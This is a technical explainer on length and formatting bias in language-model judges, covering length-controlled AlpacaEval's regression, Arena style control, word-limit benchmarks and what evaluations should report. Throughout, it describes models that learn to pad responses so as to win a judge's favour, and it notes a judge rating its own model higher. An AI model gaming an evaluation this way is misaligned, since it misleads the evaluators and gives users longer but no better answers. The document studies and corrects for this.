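Most win rates in these comparisons come from a language model judge that decides which of two responses is better. If the judge favours longer responses and the training labels did too, a model that has learned only to pad its responses will appear to have improved. The test then contains the same shortcut as the training data, as did the test for the network that told stars from moons by their position.

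Suppose training makes a model's responses longer but no better, and the judge picks them over the starting model's 65% of the time. A model that had learned to give better answers of the same length could also win 65%, so the win rate alone is not enough to distinguish the two. Because the judge favors length, a developer who compares ten training runs by win rate will tend to keep the ones that produce the most padding.

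### Length bias in current judges

Recent measurements of this bias disagree. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including models released as late as March 2026. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length of two responses and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. They conclude that this bias is now much smaller than studies from 2023 reported.

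Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five of the same judges on 50 pairs in which one response was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should call these pairs ties. The share of verdicts for the longer response minus the share for the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It was −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, but with only 50 pairs, these two values could be due to chance. Soumik also tested 25 pairs in which the shorter response was cut off partway through. All five judges chose the complete response at least 88% of the time, so even those that favoured padding can recognise useful content.

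All five judges appear in both studies, so newer models can't explain the disagreement, but the measures differ. MT-Bench pairs differ in quality as well as length, so a correlation across them mixes the two. If better answers tend to be longer, even an unbiased judge would show a positive correlation, and a value near zero doesn't prove that a judge ignores length. All 21 values are also surprisingly small, since chance alone would typically move a correlation by about 0.02 with MT-Bench's 2,391 comparisons. Soumik's pairs isolate length better, but there are few of them.

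*MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that some judges of responses about images also strongly favour the wordier of two answers with the same meaning. It is safest to assume that the bias varies between judges. A developer can easily check a particular judge with pairs of answers in which one is a padded version of the other.

### The regression behind length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval 2 compares every model with a fixed baseline, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. For each of the 805 prompts, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the evaluated model's response is better than the baseline's. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi et al., 2024) keeps the prompts and the judge and changes only the calculation, to estimate what the win rate would be if the model's responses were as long as the baseline's.

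The first step is to fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and prompt $x$, it predicts that the model wins with probability

$$\sigma\Bigg(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{s}\right)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Bigg)$$

where $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the two responses. The model term is the same for every prompt and measures how good the model is overall compared with the baseline. In the length term, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and $\phi$ measures how strongly the verdicts on this model follow length. The function tanh levels off at 1, so a response three standard deviations longer than the baseline's gets hardly any more credit than one that is two standard deviations longer. In the prompt term, $\gamma_x$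 measures how difficult the prompt is for the baseline, and the $\psi$ values let that difficulty affect each model differently. This allows for a baseline that is much better at coding, say, than at other tasks.

The prompt difficulties come from a joint fit to all the models on the leaderboard. The remaining numbers come from a separate fit for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the scores of the others.

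The second step is to set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all prompts:

$$100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\Big]$$

Suppose a hypothetical model has a model term of 0.1 and a prompt term of zero. Its responses are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and $\phi$ is 0.8, so the length term is $0.8\times\tanh(1)$, or 0.61. The terms add up to 0.71, which gives a raw win rate of 67%. Removing the length term leaves 0.1, which gives a controlled win rate of 52.5%. If the model's responses were instead one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's, its raw win rate would be about 38%, but its controlled win rate would still be 52.5%.

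The length-controlled result can still be read as a win rate. The baseline scores 50% against itself, and if one model beats another 60% of the time, the other wins 40%. Dividing a win rate by response length would usually break both properties.

The estimate of $\phi$ depends on the length difference varying from prompt to prompt. If a model's responses were 500 to 700 characters longer than the baseline's on every prompt, the length term would be almost constant, and the same wins could be attributed to either model quality or length. Dubois and colleagues add a weak penalty on $\phi$, which favours quality as the explanation, so the correction may be too small for a uniformly verbose model.

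### Tests of the correction

Dubois and colleagues tested whether the correction brings scores closer to human judgment by comparing AlpacaEval's ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the responses of two anonymous models. Over 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 with the correction. The improvement has a p-value of 0.07, so it is encouraging but could be due to chance.

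Controlling for length changed some models' ranks considerably. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose responses averaged 1,140 characters compared with the baseline's 2,049, rose 20 places as its win rate increased from 15.8% to 30.2%. A model based on Mistral that averaged 2,616 characters dropped 8 places as its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%.

The researchers also told six models to answer as concisely or in as much detail as possible. A score that ignored length would change only if the content became better or worse.

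| Model | Win rate | Brief | Normal | Detailed | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | raw | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 41.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% | 9.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | raw | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% | 10.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | controlled | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% | 0.7 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | raw | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% | 13.8 |
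| GPT-4, June 2023 | controlled | 21.6% | 30.2% | 33.8% | 12.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | raw | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% | 15.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | raw | 7.4% | 9.2% | 12.8% | 5.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | controlled | 15.8% | 19.3% | 22.0% | 6.2 |
| Alpaca 7B | raw | 2.0% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 0.9 |
| Alpaca 7B | controlled | 4.5% | 5.9% | 6.8% | 2.3 |

Relative to each model's average score, the variation between the three prompts fell from 25% to 10%. In percentage points, most of the improvement came from GPT-4 Turbo, whose range shrank from 41 to 10, and Mixtral, whose range shrank from 11 to less than 1. Claude 2.1's range fell only from 15 to 12, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's grew slightly. Asking Claude 2.1 for detail still raised its controlled win rate by 5 points, enough to tie with GPT-4 answering normally.

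*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a similar test on a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to obey word limits. Changing only the word limit moved the model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. A difference of a few points between two models' length-controlled win rates may therefore still reflect how much each model writes.

### Style control

In 2024, Chatbot Arena (now Arena) added a similar correction, called style control, to its ranking based on human votes (LMSYS, 2024). Style control adds four features to the Bradley-Terry model: response length in tokens and the numbers of Markdown headers, bold elements and lists. Each feature has its own coefficient, so a model that wins partly by writing long, heavily formatted answers no longer gets full credit for those wins. On difficult prompts, the change moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet into a tie for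 first place.

Length matters most among these features. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and emotional tone to the regression and reported a coefficient of 0.238 for answer length, compared with 0.029 for headers. This means that a one-unit increase in the length feature, as scaled in the regression, raises the win rate in an even contest from 50% to about 56%. With the extended controls, Grok-3 and an experimental Llama 4 model dropped in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose. These are associations in voting data, so part of the length coefficient could reflect a preference for more complete answers.

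The formatting features would matter more with a judge model than with human voters. Soumik gave five judge models the same content with and without Markdown, and four of them strongly preferred the formatted version. On 30 of these pairs, those four chose Markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators averaged 57%. Controlling the win rate only for length would not remove this bias.

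### Comparison at matched lengths

A simpler method, the length-balanced win rate, averages the win rate on prompts where the model's response is longer than the baseline's with the win rate on prompts where it is shorter. It doesn't assume any particular curve for the effect of length. When Dubois and colleagues tested it, its correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.95 and its scores varied by 15% between the brief, normal and detailed prompts, so it improved on the raw win rate but less than the regression did.

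The method is unreliable when one group is small. If a model writes more than the baseline on 780 of 805 prompts, the other 25 prompts determine half of its score, and chance would typically move that score by about 5 points. The method also controls only for which response is longer, not by how much. Comparing responses within narrow ranges of length, as Singhal and colleagues did with rewards, would fix this but leave even fewer prompts in each group.

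### Length limits in the prompt

The word-limit study objects that these corrections all assume there is a right length to compare at. The right answer to a request for information about a tennis player could be three sentences or several pages, depending on where the reader will see it. The study's solution is to put the length in the prompt.

One benchmark adds a word limit to 802 AlpacaEval prompts. The limit for each prompt is the length of the shortest answer from three strong models, and that answer also serves as the baseline. A response that exceeds the limit loses automatically. Otherwise, a judge compares it with the baseline without seeing the limit. Padding a response beyond the baseline's length therefore never helps, but a judge biased toward length may still undervalue a shorter answer.

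The resulting win rates reflect both response quality and compliance with the length limit, so they need to be reported alongside violation rates. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit on 49% of prompts and won 29% of its comparisons, which means it won about 58% of those where it complied. Llama-3-8B-Instruct exceeded the limit on only 7% of prompts and won 22.5% of its comparisons, or about 24% of those where it complied.

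Length-instruction fine-tuning (LIFT) trains models to follow such limits by turning an ordinary preference pair into two new ones. In the stale bread example, the chosen response has 26 words and the rejected one has 7. With a limit of 36 words, both responses comply and the label stays the same. With a limit of 15 words, the chosen response is too long, so "Because it dries out in the air" becomes the better one. As in response-conditioned training, the short answer wins for a reason stated in the prompt.

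After ordinary DPO, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model exceeded the limit on 66% of prompts. R-DPO with the stronger of two penalties reduced this to 45%, and LIFT reduced it to 7%. When the researchers cut the limits to a tenth, the DPO model broke nearly all of them, while the LIFT model still broke fewer than 10%. R-DPO's penalty made responses shorter in general but didn't teach the model to follow a given limit. LIFT uses only maximum lengths and one fixed wording, so these results don't show how well models would follow a request for at least 500 words.

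### Controls in use in 2026

Style control was still in use in 2026. In *Text style control is out of sync*, a user named andreferretti pointed out that Gemini Flash 3.5 was in Arena's top ten but missing from the published style-control data, and a maintainer added it. Scale AI runs another ranking based on human votes. Its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* from September 2025 describes controls for response length, Markdown and loading time.

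Length-controlled AlpacaEval remains common in research on preference training, mostly with small open models. Huang and colleagues used it in 2026 for models with 8 billion parameters. It can still show differences between models of that size, since the controlled win rates in that study were far from 100%. No published comparison appears to establish whether it still separates the strongest current models. It may not, because the baseline dates from 2023 and a win rate can't exceed 100%. Adding 0.2 to the model term raises the win rate by about 5 points near 50%, but by only about 1 point near 95%. A stronger baseline would restore some of the benchmark's ability to tell models apart, but the new scores would not be directly comparable with the old ones.

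### When length carries real merit

The objection that length carries real information applies to evaluation as well as to reward models. If adding proving times makes a sourdough recipe both longer and more useful, a score that holds length fixed leaves out some of the recipe's quality.

For example, a model might write responses as long as the baseline's on half of the prompts and win 50% of those comparisons. On the other half, it might add useful steps that the baseline omits and win 75%. Its raw win rate would be 62.5%. If we ignore the prompt term and the penalty on $\phi$, the regression fits these results perfectly with a model term of zero and a length term of 1.1 on the half with longer responses. The controlled win rate is then 50%, giving the model no credit for the useful steps. A model that added only padding would produce the same numbers if the judge favored padding, so the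 regression can't distinguish the two cases.

The controlled win rate can be defended as a narrower measure of which model would do better at the same length, and readers who also value detail can look at the raw win rate. That is a fair reason to publish it, but the estimate may still be wrong. No one has judged responses of equal length, so the regression predicts the result from responses of different lengths. A model that had to shorten its recipe might drop the proving times or the introduction.

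Length-controlled scores agreed more closely with human votes than uncorrected scores did. If the correction had mostly removed merit that people care about, we would expect the agreement to get worse. But the voters may have favoured length themselves, which is why Chatbot Arena later introduced style control. The result therefore suggests only that the GPT-4 judge gave length more weight than people did. Dubois and colleagues compared no correction with a full one, and a partial correction might match human judgment even better.

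In the test with brief and detailed prompts, GPT-4 Turbo's controlled win rate fell from 50% to 41.9% when it had to be concise. Either the concise answers lacked something the judge valued, or the correction for length was too small. A more direct test would have a model match the baseline's length on every prompt and compare its new win rate with the regression's prediction. If the new win rate were consistently lower, the correction would be giving the model credit for content it can't fit into that length.

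### A low score and the length correction

A length-controlled score can be hard to interpret on its own, as one preference-training experiment shows. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on pairs of responses from two small models, always marking the 3-billion-parameter model's response as better than the 1.5-billion-parameter model's. They then had GPT-4o relabel the same pairs, which changed about one label in five, and trained a second model on the new labels. The two models had similar averages over 11 benchmarks, 63.4 with the size-based labels and 62.9 with GPT-4o's, but the model trained on GPT-4o's labels did noticeably worse on AlpacaEval 2.

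Geng and colleagues think the length correction is the likely cause. GPT-4o probably favoured longer responses when it relabelled the pairs, and the model trained on its labels wrote about 200 more characters per response on the AlpacaEval prompts. In the original pairs, the chosen responses were shorter on average than the rejected ones (709 tokens against 777), so relabelling may have reversed a mild preference for brevity.

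This explanation is incomplete because the correction only removes the advantage that the regression attributes to length. If GPT-4o's labels had made the model's responses longer but otherwise equally good, its raw win rate should have been higher than the other model's and its controlled win rate about the same. A lower controlled win rate means either that the model's responses were worse at equal length, by this judge's standard, or that the correction removed more than the judge's length bias had added.

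The difference in length is also small. If the standard deviation of the length differences were 1,000 characters and $\phi$ were 0.8, an extra 200 characters would change the win rate by at most about 4 percentage points. Both values are invented, but a much larger gap would suggest another cause. Raw win rates for the two models would help show whether the length correction explains the gap. If the model with GPT-4o's labels also lost on the raw score despite its longer responses, the correction could not be the main reason for its loss.

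### What to report

A report on preference training should give raw and length-controlled win rates for both the starting and trained models. If training raises the raw win rate from 30% to 45% but the length-controlled rate only from 30% to 31%, most of the gain came with extra length, and the next step is to check some of the longer responses for new content. If both rise by a similar amount, length is a less likely explanation. The report should also name the judge. Dubois and colleagues found that three judges ranked five models in the same order, but Mistral Large's win rate was 28% with one judge and 45.5% when it judged itself.

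Reporting only the average length is not enough, because a model that writes 50 tokens half the time and 750 the other half has the same average as one that always writes 400. The full distribution would show the difference, and the share of responses that reach the token limit would show whether the model has trouble stopping. Plotting the length differences from the baseline would show whether they vary enough for the regression to estimate the effect of length.

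Length-controlled scores can still be gamed, so the report should also include results on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems, code with tests and instructions with verifiable requirements. Padding doesn't help a wrong answer pass these checks, and the checks don't depend on a judge's preferences. The model should write its answers out in full, because multiple-choice scores can hide a collapse.
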